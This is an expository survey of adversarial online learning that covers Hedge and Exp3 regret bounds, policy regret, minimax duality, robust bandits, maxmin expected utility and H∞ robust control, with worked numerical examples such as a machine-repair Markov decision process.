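# Adversarial online learning and its use in control and reinforcement learning

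## Online learning against an opponent with no model

Online learning is the study of a learner that makes repeated decisions as its data arrive. In each round, the learner picks an action, suffers a loss, and observes some of what happened. Most of statistics assumes that the data come from one fixed probability distribution, so past data help predict future data. Adversarial online learning drops this assumption. An opponent, called the adversary, can choose any losses within a few stated limits, usually that each loss lies between 0 and 1. The theorems hold for every sequence of losses within those limits.

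Spam filtering is the textbook example of an adversarial problem. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that spammers change their messages to get past the filter, so old spam is a poor sample of new spam. He also counts the stock market as adversarial. It does not play against any one small investor, but other traders would exploit a lasting regularity until it was gone. One model covers both cases because the theorems do not depend on whether the source of the losses has intentions.

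The subject began in game theory. James Hannan (1957) studied a player who repeats a game with a known payoff table and sees the opponent's move each time, and David Blackwell did founding work on the same problem. Baños (1968) studied a player who does not know the table and sees only its own payoffs. Computer scientists later arrived at Baños's problem independently, and Auer and colleagues (2002) gave it its current name, the nonstochastic multi-armed bandit. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) recount this history in their survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

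### The game and how to keep score

The learner chooses one of N actions in each of T rounds. Researchers often call the actions "experts", since choosing an action can represent following one adviser for that round. Round t goes as follows.

1. The learner settles on probabilities p_t(1), …, p_t(N) over the actions.
2. The adversary picks a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1 for every action i.
3. The learner draws an action A_t from its probabilities and suffers the loss ℓ_t(A_t).
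4. The learner sees some or all of the round's losses.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and so may be able to compute p_t exactly, but it must fix the losses before it knows the result of the random draw. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) identifies this condition as crucial.

No learner can promise a small total loss in this game, because the adversary is free to set every loss to 1. The theory compares the learner with something that faces the same losses. *External regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight, with the adversary's choices held as they were:

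R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(A_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i)

The learner draws its actions at random, so R_T is random too, and the standard theorems bound its expected value. The aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The guarantee is relative, so if all N actions are terrible, a learner with zero regret also does terribly.

Step 4 comes in two versions. With *full information*, the learner sees the losses of all N actions. An investor too small to move prices, for example, can calculate from the day's prices what every other portfolio would have earned. With *bandit feedback*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. A doctor sees how a patient does on the prescribed treatment and learns nothing directly about the others. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement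 Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, stress that the doctor's decisions therefore shape the data and affect how well treatments can be compared later.

An *oblivious* adversary fixes all the losses before play starts, while an *adaptive* adversary may choose ℓ_t based on the learner's past actions A_1, …, A_{t−1}. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the example of a rigged casino whose owner watches how a gambler plays and sets the machines accordingly. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines a limited kind of adaptive adversary, the *m-memory-bounded* adversary, whose losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions. A penalty for switching actions is a case with m = 1, since the loss depends on the current action and the one before it.

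### Why the learner must randomise

If the learner's rule is deterministic, the adversary can run it in advance to find every action the learner will play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a sequence of losses that exploits this. In rounds where the learner will play action 1, action 2 has loss 0 and all other actions have loss 1. In the remaining rounds, action 1 has loss 0 and all other actions have loss 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round, for a total of T over T rounds. Exactly one of actions 1 and 2 has loss 0 in each round, so their total losses add up to T and at least one of the totals is at most T/2. Every deterministic rule therefore has regret of at least T/2 on the sequence built against it.

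A natural rule that falls into this trap is "follow the leader", which plays the action with the lowest total loss so far. The rule works very well when the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and the learner sees the losses of all actions. Seldin sets an exercise to prove that, in this case, the learner's shortfall against the action with the lowest mean loss stays below a constant, however long the game. But suppose an adversary chooses the losses and gives actions 1 and 2 losses of 0.5 and 0 in round 1. The learner plays action 2 in round 2, so the adversary gives action 2 a loss of 1 and action 1 a loss of 0. Action 1 now has the lower total, so the learner plays it in round 3 and the adversary gives it the loss of 1. If the adversary continues this way, after 101 rounds the learner has lost at least 100, while the two actions have total losses of 50.5 and 50.

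An oblivious adversary is enough for all of this. Against a deterministic learner, it can simulate everything an adaptive adversary would observe, so the distinction matters only when the learner randomises.

### Hedge

The standard remedy is to spread probability over the actions and shift it gradually towards those that have done well. Write L_t(i) for the total loss of action i up to round t. The *Hedge* rule, also called exponential weights, plays action i in round t with probability

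p_t(i) = exp(−η L_{t−1}(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η L_{t−1}(j))

where η > 0 is a learning rate that the user picks. Vovk (1990) and Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) published early forms of the rule, and *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025), which uses it as a tool, also credits Freund and Schapire (1997).

A three-round example with two experts, A and B, shows how the weights change. With η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, each unit of loss halves an expert's weight. B loses 1 in each of the first two rounds, and A loses 1 in the third.

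| Round | Weights of A and B | Probabilities | Losses | Hedge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0 and 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 and 1/4 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 1 and 0 | 4/5 |

Hedge's expected total loss is 49/30, or about 1.63. The better expert, A, lost 1 in total, so the expected regret is about 0.63. The largest share of Hedge's loss came in round 3, when the adversary made A lose after Hedge had put most of its weight on A. The proof of the regret bound shows that an adversary cannot gain from this tactic for long.

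The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, W_t = Σ_i exp(−η L_t(i)), called a potential. It starts at W_0 = N. In the example, it falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, then 0.75.

A good expert keeps the potential up. If L* is the total loss of the best expert, then the sum is at least as large as that expert's own weight:

W_T ≥ exp(−η L*)

Hedge's own losses drag the potential down. Dividing one round's potential by that of the round before gives

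W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i))

which is the average of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss of an action drawn from Hedge's own probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits such averages for any random quantity X between 0 and 1. It gives

W_t / W_{t−1} ≤ exp(−η m_t + η²/8)

where m_t is Hedge's expected loss in round t. So whenever Hedge expects to lose a lot, the potential must fall a lot. Write M for the sum of the m_t. Multiplying the T inequalities together yields W_T ≤ N exp(−ηM + η²T/8), and setting this against the lower bound and taking logarithms yields

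M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left side is the regret in terms of Hedge's expected losses. In the three-round example the right side is 1 + 0.26 = 1.26, comfortably above the 0.63 that Hedge incurred. The first term is the price of learning slowly and the other the price of overreacting. They are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is

√(T ln N / 2)

and no other η makes the bound smaller.

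With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107. The learner's average loss is therefore at most about 0.011 a round above the best expert's, even though the learner started with no idea which expert was good and the opponent knew its algorithm. Increasing the number of experts to 1,000 raises the regret bound only to about 186. Lowering the bound to 0.001 a round with 10 experts takes about 1.15 million rounds.

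The choice of η above requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that a rate that shrinks with time, √(4 ln N / t), achieves a bound of √(T ln N), about 152 in the example, without that knowledge. The starting weights need not be equal either. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) applies the same potential argument to arbitrary starting weights that sum to one, and the bound for an expert with starting weight w then contains ln(1/w) in place of ln N. A learner can thus give more weight to the experts it favours at the start, and this term grows only logarithmically in 1/w if the best expert started with a small weight.

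No other algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. Suppose the adversary sets each entry in the loss table by tossing a fair coin. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2, but the best of the N rows does better than T/2 by luck. Seldin cites the theorem that this margin approaches √(T ln N / 2) as N and T grow. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree down to the constant, which he calls "an extremely rare case". Random losses are about as bad for Hedge as any that an intelligent adversary could choose.

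The potential argument also requires no assumption about how the losses are generated. It holds whether the losses are fixed in advance or chosen by an adaptive adversary that has seen the learner's past actions, provided the adversary chooses each round's losses before the learner draws its action. Hedge's bound on expected external regret in the full-information game therefore also holds against adaptive adversaries.

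### Exp3: learning from one's own losses only

Hedge needs the losses of all N actions, and under bandit feedback the learner has one of them. Exp3, which Auer and colleagues introduced, fills in the rest with estimates. If the learner played action i, it divides the loss it saw by the probability with which it played i. For every other action it records 0:

estimate of ℓ_t(i) = ℓ_t(i) / p_t(i) if A_t = i, and 0 otherwise

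If an action has true loss 0.6 and the learner plays it one time in ten, the estimate is 6 when the learner plays it and 0 otherwise, so the estimate's average equals the true loss. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes Exp3 as Hedge run on these estimates.

The estimates are right on average but wild, since an action that the learner plays with probability 0.001 can produce an estimate of 1,000. Hoeffding's lemma needs a quantity with a limited range, so the sharp version of the proof fails here. A cruder inequality, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, takes its place, and the learner's cost of overreacting becomes η/2 times the sum, over rounds and actions, of p_t(i) times the squared estimate. This looks dangerous, but the terms cancel. A rarely played action yields an enormous squared estimate, of order 1/p_t(i)², but it does so only with probability p_t(i), and the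 sum gives it a weight of only p_t(i). Each action therefore contributes at most 1 per round on average, and all of them together at most N. With full information the corresponding figure is 1. The regret is then at most

(ln N)/η + ηNT/2

and the best choice of η turns this into √(2TN ln N).

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round, compared with 107 for Hedge. It is about 6.3 times larger because seeing one loss per round instead of ten adds a factor of √10, and the cruder inequality adds a factor of 2. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every bandit algorithm has a regret of at least √(TN)/20 on some problem, so the dependence on √N is unavoidable. Later algorithms have removed the logarithm from the upper bound.

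The bound of 679 holds against an oblivious adversary. The proof compares the learner with one action that stays the same across all the learner's random draws. An oblivious adversary writes its table in advance, so the best action in hindsight is the same in every run. An adaptive adversary may produce a different table, and so a different best action, each time. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) warns that a bound on pseudo-regret, which is weaker than one on expected regret, need not carry over to adaptive adversaries. The variant Exp3.P fixes this by adding a small bias to the estimates and mixing in some uniform exploration. Its bound on expected regret holds against adaptive adversaries, but it is a weak guarantee. For the same numbers, it is about 2,680 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.27 a round.

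### Adding a state

In the settings discussed so far, the learner's action affects its loss in the current round and, at most, the adversary's later choices. In control and reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also change the state in which it acts next. Seldin illustrates the difference with medical treatment. Treating one patient does not affect the condition of the next patient, but each treatment of the same patient changes his condition before the next treatment. Three models of such problems recur in the literature.

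A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a loss ℓ(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from s to s′ under a. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Play may run continuously for T rounds or be split into K episodes of H steps each, with the state reset at the start of each episode.

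For a small example, take a machine that is sound or worn. Each day its owner either runs it or repairs it. Running a sound machine costs 0 and leaves it worn the next morning. Running a worn machine costs 0.5, and it stays worn. A repair costs 0.7 and leaves it sound the next morning. (All the transition probabilities here are 0 or 1, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

A *Markov game* is an MDP with an opponent, whose action b also affects the losses ℓ(s, a, b) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b). Suppose a second operator uses the same machine at night, either gently or hard. Gentle use changes nothing, but hard use adds 0.2 to that day's bill and leaves the machine worn by morning, even if the owner has just repaired it.

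A *linear dynamical system* is the basic model of control engineering. Its state x and the learner's input u are vectors of numbers, and the next state is

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

where A and B are fixed matrices and w_t is a disturbance. The adversary, if there is one, picks the disturbances. The loss depends on the state and the input, for instance the square of each added together. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, with A = 0.8 and B = 1, and let the controller apply u = −0.5x. If the room is 5 degrees too warm and the sun adds 1, the next reading is 4 − 2.5 + 1 = 2.5. The single degree that the sun added does not vanish after one round. With this controller 0.3 of it is left a round later and 0.09 a round after that. With no controller, the figures would be 0.8 and 0.64. How long the past lingers depends on the policy, and in a system with A above 1 and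 no control the effect of each disturbance grows.

### What would have happened otherwise

Regret is harder to calculate when the environment has state, because the current loss depends on earlier actions. The record of a game gives the loss each action would have incurred in the states the learner reached, but a different policy would have reached other states.

The machine example shows how badly this can mislead. If Hedge chooses between "run" and "repair" each day and sees both costs, it drifts towards always running, because running costs less that day in either state. Its external regret against the better of the two fixed actions is as small as the theorem guarantees, but its cost stays close to 0.5 a day indefinitely. The policy "repair whenever the machine is worn" costs 0.7 every other day, an average of 0.35 a day.

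Comparing the learner with policies instead of fixed actions is sensible only if each policy is scored on the states it would have reached itself. Over 100 days from a sound start, an owner who always runs the machine pays 49.5. The repair policy would have cost 35, because the machine would have been worn on only 50 of those days, at 0.7 per repair. Scoring the repair policy on the states that actually occurred, with the machine worn on 99 days, gives 99 × 0.7 = 69.3 and makes the owner seem to have nothing to regret. In an MDP where the adversary chooses only the losses, the correct comparison is still external regret, because the losses for every state and action stay the same and the transition probabilities determine which states the other policy would have visited. The learner must know those probabilities or learn them.

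Even this can fail when there is an opponent. Suppose the night operator runs the machine hard after any second day in a row without a repair. The owner who always runs it now pays 69.3 over the 100 days, 99 of which are followed by hard nights. If those nights are held fixed, the repair policy would have cost 89.1, since the machine would be worn every morning regardless. But the operator was reacting to the lack of repairs. The repair policy never leaves two days in a row without one, so every night would be gentle and the cost would be 35. The owner's regret is therefore −19.8 if the operator's moves are held fixed, or +34.3 if the operator responds to the repair policy.

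External regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Arora and colleagues call this comparison "peculiar", because in it the adversary reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly plays another. External regret is still useful in game theory, where an equilibrium also means that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. For a learner whose opponent does respond, Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with what the best fixed policy would have suffered had the adversary reacted to that policy. *Value regret* compares the learner's total with the total it could have guaranteed had it known the true game from the start, which avoids the hindsight question of how the opponent would have reacted to different play.

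## Arguments for treating an unknown environment as a worst-case player

A worn machine and the sun heating a room have no intent to do harm, so treating either as an adversary needs a justification. Researchers have given several. Some justify it only as a method of proof, while others are meant to show that a sensible agent should plan for the worst.

### A bound for every sequence

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected regret is at most 107 on every table of losses. If a random process generates the losses, the overall expected regret is an average over the tables it can produce, so it is also at most 107. This holds for every probability model of the losses, including models with independent draws, a long memory or a trend that reverses halfway through, so Hedge can be used without knowing which model is right.

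The most modest argument for imagining an opponent is that it is shorthand for "every sequence". Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, quote Cover and Shenhar (1977), who assume that "the sequence is an outcome of a game against a malevolent intelligent nature". Using this shorthand doesn't require believing that such a nature exists.

When the losses are independent draws from fixed distributions, the bound also limits how far Hedge's expected total loss can exceed that of the action with the lowest mean. The best action in hindsight is the one with the lowest actual total, so its expected total is no higher than that action's. If the lowest mean loss is 0.3 a round, then Hedge's expected total over 10,000 rounds is at most 3,107.

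The argument assumes that losses are bounded and compares the learner with the best fixed action, which can be a poor standard. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) describes a game of T rounds in which the learner and the environment each pick a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between them. In round t, the environment draws its number uniformly from the interval between (t−1)/T and t/T, so its numbers drift from 0 to 1 over the game. A player who knows this and always picks the middle of the interval loses 0.25 in total for any T. The best fixed number is about 1/2, and it loses about T/4, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. A learner with zero regret may also lose 2,500, so its regret bound is almost useless even though it is true.

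The argument also takes the table of losses as given. When the learner's actions change the state, as in the machine example, a theorem about "every sequence" must specify whether the adversary's sequence consists of losses, disturbances or transitions. The later results depend heavily on which of these it is.

### The hardest random process

A sceptic can accept all this and still suspect that the worst-case bound is far larger than any random process would require. Abernethy and colleagues prove otherwise for the best possible learner. Consider the smallest regret that a learner can guarantee against every adversary. Their theorem, an instance of *minimax duality*, equates it with the regret in a reversed game. In each round of the reversed game, the adversary announces the probability distribution from which it will draw its move, and the learner then replies. With f for the learner's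 choice,

worst-case regret = max over random processes of E[ Σ_t min_f E(ℓ_t(f) | past) − min_f Σ_t ℓ_t(f) ]

The first sum is the loss of a player who knows the process and plays the best response in every round. The second is the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For any adversary, some random process would cause the best learner just as much regret.

The proof starts from the last round. Letting the adversary choose a distribution over its moves instead of a single move does not help it, since an average cannot exceed the largest value, but it makes the payoff linear in the adversary's choice. If the losses are convex in the learner's choice, or the learner may randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies, and the value of the round is the same if the adversary reveals its distribution first. The same step works for the round before, with the value of the last round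 added to the payoff, and so on back to round 1. The theorem requires compact sets of choices (roughly, closed and bounded ones) and losses that are continuous and bounded.

Suppose that a game has two experts and two rounds, and that a fair coin decides in each round which expert has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0. Every learner then has an expected total loss of 1. Half the time, the same expert loses both rounds and the other finishes with a loss of 0. Otherwise, each expert finishes with a loss of 1. The better expert's expected loss is therefore 1/2, so the expected regret is 1/2 whatever the learner does.

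The learner can also hold its expected regret to 1/2 against any losses of 0 or 1. It picks an expert at random in round 1, then follows the leader in round 2, or picks at random again if the two are tied. Suppose one expert leads after round 1. The learner's expected loss so far is 1/2. If the leader incurs a loss of 1 in round 2, the learner's expected total is 1.5 and the better expert's total is 1. If it does not, the learner's expected total stays at 0.5 and the leader's stays at 0. The expected regret is 1/2 in both cases, the same amount that the coin forces.

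Over T rounds of coin tosses, the difference between the experts' losses is a random walk that moves one step up or down each round. The better expert loses less than T/2 by half of the final difference. A walk of T steps ends at an average distance of about √(2T/π) from its start, so the regret is about

√(T / (2π))

or 40 when T = 10,000. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, explain why no adversary does better against the best learner. The hardest adversary can always be "balanced", meaning that it gives both experts the same expected result in every round. All that remains for it to choose is how often to let them tie, and a tie wastes a round.

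Thomas Cover found the matching algorithm in the 1960s. It follows each expert with the probability that this expert would finish ahead if coin tosses settled all the remaining rounds. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) credits Cover, and Karlin and Peres, with the bound √(T/(2π)) + 1/2 on the algorithm's regret. In the example, this bound is less than 41, while Hedge's bound for two experts is 59. Gravin and colleagues show that no version of Hedge, or mixture of versions, is the best algorithm. The extra 19 therefore comes from Hedge and its proof, since the worst-case model adds no regret here beyond what a fair coin would cause.

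The coin example also shows that regret can have little to do with ignorance. Someone who knows the coin is fair still can't guess the next toss any better, so he has the same regret of 40, all of it due to the better expert's luck.

Abernethy and colleagues cite a remark by Vovk that, for some important problems, the adversarial bounds are "only a tiny amount worse" than average-case bounds for some random strategies of nature. The remark doesn't cover all random strategies, and the hardest process may have strong dependence between rounds. They also find problems in which the hardest process with independent, identically distributed moves causes regret of a smaller order than the worst case. Duality therefore justifies the worst case to someone who wants protection against all random processes, but gives less reason for it to someone content to assume independent draws.

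Treating the environment as a worst-case player does not settle the case where the opponent reacts to the learner. In *Online Learning*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) prove that the hardest adversary can be oblivious, but they stress that this result depends on external regret. Gravin and colleagues note that it fails for policy regret, which grows linearly in their setting.

State alone is less of an obstacle. Bhatia and Sridharan (2020), in *Online learning with dynamics*, extend duality to a learner whose policies move a state according to rules it knows, while the adversary picks a loss and a disturbance in each round. They score every alternative policy on the states it would have reached under the same disturbances. Their regret bound has one term for the richness of the policy class and another for stability, which is the gap between the learner's loss in its present state and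 the loss it would have had if it had played its present policy from the start. In the room-temperature example, the controller leaves only 0.3 of a disturbance after one round, so the effects of an old policy soon fade and the gap is small for a learner that changes policy slowly. Lower bounds show that both terms are necessary. Like most results from duality, this one proves that a good algorithm exists without constructing it.

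### A world larger than the learner

Instead of assuming an adversary, a learner can start with a list of hypotheses about the environment and try to find the true one. Guarantees for such a learner usually need *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is on the list. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that no agent in the physical world can rely on this assumption. An exact description of the world as a Markov process would have an astronomical number of states, and working out its consequences would take far more computation than the agent has. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities may describe how objects move when a household robot pushes them, but the behavior of the people in the house may depend on what the robot did last week.

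Other learners make the difficulty worse, because even a very powerful learner cannot avoid it by being larger than its environment. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Suppose the game is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and Alice wins if they match. Each assumes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. To do well under this assumption, Alice must estimate Bob's bias and change her play as her estimate changes. Her play then has no fixed bias, so Bob's assumption about her is false, and her assumption about him is false for the same reason.

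They could add such adaptive strategies to their lists, but a strategy that does well against everything on the longer list may again be missing from it. Finding a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own successful learners is the *grain-of-truth problem*. Kosoy and Pathak regard it as open, despite progress with reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the device. They connect the problem with AI alignment, which Kosoy and Pathak see as a learning problem among AI systems and users who only partly know each other.

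The learner will therefore often lack a guarantee that depends on realizability, but this does not imply that it should assume the worst about everything. One could instead keep the imperfect hypotheses and add an error term to the regret bound, proportional to their distance from the truth. Appel and Kosoy reply that this typically requires a hypothesis that is accurate across all states, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail outside the region they were made for.

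Another option is an *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a given class. The difficulty is the size of the class. With 30 states and two actions, there are about a billion deterministic policies. If the learner ran Exp3 and treated each policy as an action, it would need about 45 billion rounds before the regret bound fell below the trivial bound of T. Learners can avoid this only by exploiting structure that the policies share.

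Kosoy and Pathak favour a compromise, robust bandits, in which each hypothesis describes part of the environment and an adversary controls the rest. The argument seems to support an adversary only for whatever the learner cannot model. Robust bandits also bring back a weaker form of realizability, since one of the partial descriptions must be true.

### Maximising the worst expected outcome

A more ambitious argument, from decision theory, treats worst-case reasoning as part of rational choice. Its standard example is the Ellsberg paradox, discussed in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024). Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red from urn II as highly as one on black, but they value both below the same bets on urn I. No single probability q of drawing red from urn II fits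 these preferences. The two bets on urn II would be worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to 100, so they cannot both be worth less than the $50 expected from a bet on urn I.

A *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, does fit. Suppose that the agent's set contains every chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6 and that it values each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set. Red from urn II is then worth $40, and so is black, while either colour from urn I is worth $50. In general, the agent picks the action a that maximises

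min over p in the credal set of E_p[u(a)]

where u is its utility. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989).

Gilboa and Schmeidler depart from expected utility by weakening the independence axiom and adding an axiom of uncertainty aversion. The usual independence axiom requires that if an agent likes f as much as g, it also likes a coin toss between f and h as much as a coin toss between g and h. Their version requires this only when h is a sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion requires that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

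Urn II shows why the two versions differ. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. It wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40. This violates independence. Since red is as good as black, replacing red with black in the toss should not change its value, and the result is just the bet on black. Randomizing helps only because the contents of the urn are settled before the toss. Hedge depends on the same order of events, since the adversary sets the losses before the learner draws its action.

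Bayesians object that this makes the agent undo its own choices. The agent will buy the coin-toss bet for $45 because it values the bet at $50. If the coin lands on red, the agent then holds a plain bet on red, which its rule values at $40, so it will sell the bet back for $41. The same happens if the coin lands on black, so the agent loses $4 either way. A Bayesian who thinks red and black are equally likely values the bet at $50 both before and after the toss, and so keeps it.

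The best answer is to judge whole plans at the start. The plan "toss the coin and keep the bet" guarantees an expected $50, so an agent that commits to it refuses the $41. Online learning fits this reading well, because the designer chooses the algorithm before play begins. The drawback is that the agent must carry out a plan that its own rule would reject halfway through. The main dispute is whether that is acceptable. The urn experiments cannot resolve it, because they are evidence of how people choose, which may or may not be how they should choose.

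Even if one accepts the axioms, they do not determine how large the credal set should be. If the set allows any losses between 0 and 1, every action has a worst-case loss of 1, and the rule does not favour any of them. The rule also ranks options by utility rather than regret, so it does not directly justify Hedge. Kosoy points out that choosing under a credal set is mathematically the same as playing a game against an opponent, but the opponent only represents an aversion to uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

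### Does the worst case cost too much?

A learner designed for an adversarial environment may miss gains when the environment is not adversarial. Bhatia and Sridharan criticize robust control for this, finding its methods often "overly conservative" for machine learning. Robust control justifies worst-case design by the small-gain theorem, a result about feedback loops.

Regret bounds avoid much of the problem because they compare losses on the sequence that occurred. If the best of 10 experts loses only 200 over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected loss is at most 307, even though its designer allowed for an adversary. Similarly, Appel and Kosoy observe that a learner with low value regret against every hypothesis on its list must earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The learner is therefore certain to benefit from a favourable environment only as far as its hypotheses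 describe what makes it favourable. Suppose it bets repeatedly on urn II, which holds 60 red balls, and somebody replaces the ball after each draw. If "exactly 60 red" is on its list, it must eventually earn about $60 a round. With only "between 40 and 60 red" on the list, it is guaranteed just the $50 a round it could average by tossing a coin to choose its bet.

Comparing the learner with fixed actions is a weaker test once the learner's actions change the state. The owner who always runs the machine has no regret against either fixed action, but the repair policy would have cost less.

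In bandit problems where each action's losses are independent draws and the best action beats the next best by an average of g a round, regret can grow as slowly as (ln T)/g. Kosoy gives such a bound for UCB, which always plays the action whose mean reward could plausibly be highest, and notes that no logarithmic bound holds against an adversary. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but ln T by only 1.5. However, UCB is deterministic, so it cannot simply replace Exp3.

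*Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms aim for both rates without advance information about whether the losses are random or adversarial. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) proposed one that starts by assuming the losses are random, keeps testing that assumption, and switches to a method for adversarial losses if a test fails. Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF (2019) needs no test. It resembles Exp3, but an action's probability falls with the inverse square of its estimated shortfall instead of exponentially. Roughly, if losses are random and an action's average loss per round is g higher than the best action's, its shortfall after t rounds is gt. With a learning rate of 1/√t, its probability is about 1/(g²t), so it adds about g × 1/(g²t) = 1/(gt) to the regret in round t. Over T rounds, this sums to about (ln T)/g. Against an oblivious adversary, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most on the order of √(TN).

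Auer and Chiang (2016) prove that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on random losses cannot also achieve expected regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries, even up to logarithmic factors. The sacrifice is small, since Bubeck and Slivkins achieve √T regret against such adversaries, up to logarithmic factors, with regret of order (ln T)² on random losses. A more important limit for control is that these results concern bandit problems, which have no state for the learner to damage.

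One can also weaken the adversary a little. Rakhlin and colleagues (2011) consider a learner that must label points between 0 and 1 and competes with rules that give one label below a threshold and the other label above it. This is easy when the points are drawn independently. But an adversary can pick the midpoint of the interval where the best threshold might lie and toss a coin for its label. The label determines which half contains the threshold, and the adversary then does the same on that half. Some threshold fits every label, but the learner is wrong half the time on average, so its expected regret over T rounds is T/2.

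This adversary needs absurd precision. By round 100, it must place its points to about 30 decimal places. A *smoothed* adversary cannot do so, because random noise shifts each point after it has chosen. For uniform noise of width γ, Rakhlin and colleagues bound the regret by

2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ)))

With 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.001, the bound is 937, compared with 5,000 for the exact adversary. Making the noise a thousand times smaller raises the bound only to 1,009. Rakhlin and colleagues overstate their result when they say that even noise exponentially small in T is enough. At γ = e^(−T), the bound exceeds T, and it is sublinear only if ln(1/γ) grows more slowly than T. They are still right that the impossibility proof for thresholds depends on a precision that few real opponents have.

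Later work, which Kosoy and Pathak survey, defines a smoothed adversary as one that must choose a distribution whose density never exceeds a fixed limit. The allowed distributions form a credal set, and this restriction makes online learning about as easy as learning from independent draws. However, the learner in that work knows the set in advance. Noise must also affect the adversary's choices, but a spammer controls the exact wording of a message. The results measure external regret, which does not account for how the adversary would have responded to a different policy, and noise does not reveal that response.

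## Worst-case design in robust control and robust Markov decision processes

Control engineers modelled disturbances as an opponent long before online learning reached their field. Controllers designed to minimise expected cost under random disturbances often performed poorly when the real system differed from its model. A project description from Lund University gives this as the reason H∞ control was introduced in the 1980s. *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) describes the aim as acceptable performance for a family of systems under many kinds of disturbance, rather than for one system under known inputs. Their book, *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, treats the task as a dynamic game between the controller and the disturbance.

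### A disturbance that pays for its energy

An unlimited disturbance could ruin any controller, so the game has to limit it somehow. Online learning usually limits the loss in each round. H∞ control instead measures the disturbance by its *energy*, the sum of its squares over the whole game, and looks for a controller that guarantees

Σ (x_t² + u_t²) ≤ γ² Σ w_t²

for every disturbance sequence when the system starts at rest. The game follows from moving the right-hand side to the left, as Mazumdar (2020), in *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory*, explains. The guarantee holds exactly when no disturbance can make Σ(x_t² + u_t²) − γ²Σw_t² positive. The controller therefore minimises this quantity and the disturbance maximises it, paying γ² for each unit of energy. A high price makes disturbances expensive and the guarantee weak.

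Take the system x′ = x + u + w, whose state stays where it is unless something pushes it. Suppose that, under best play by both sides, the payoff still to come from state x is Px² for some number P. Each round then has the payoff

x² + u² − γ²w² + P(x + u + w)²

Write y for the next state, x + u + w. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Py, and doing the same for w gives w = Py/γ². Putting both into the definition of y, with c = 1 − 1/γ², gives

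y = x / (1 + cP) and u = −[P / (1 + cP)] x

The round's payoff at these choices must equal Px², so P = 1 + P/(1 + cP), which simplifies to

cP² − cP − 1 = 0

The controller subtracts a multiple of the state, called the gain, which equals P/(1 + cP). With no adversary, γ² is infinite and c = 1, so P is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618. At γ² = 3, P is 1.823 and the gain rises to 0.823. The worst-case disturbance is then w = 0.274x, which pushes the state away from zero and grows with the state.

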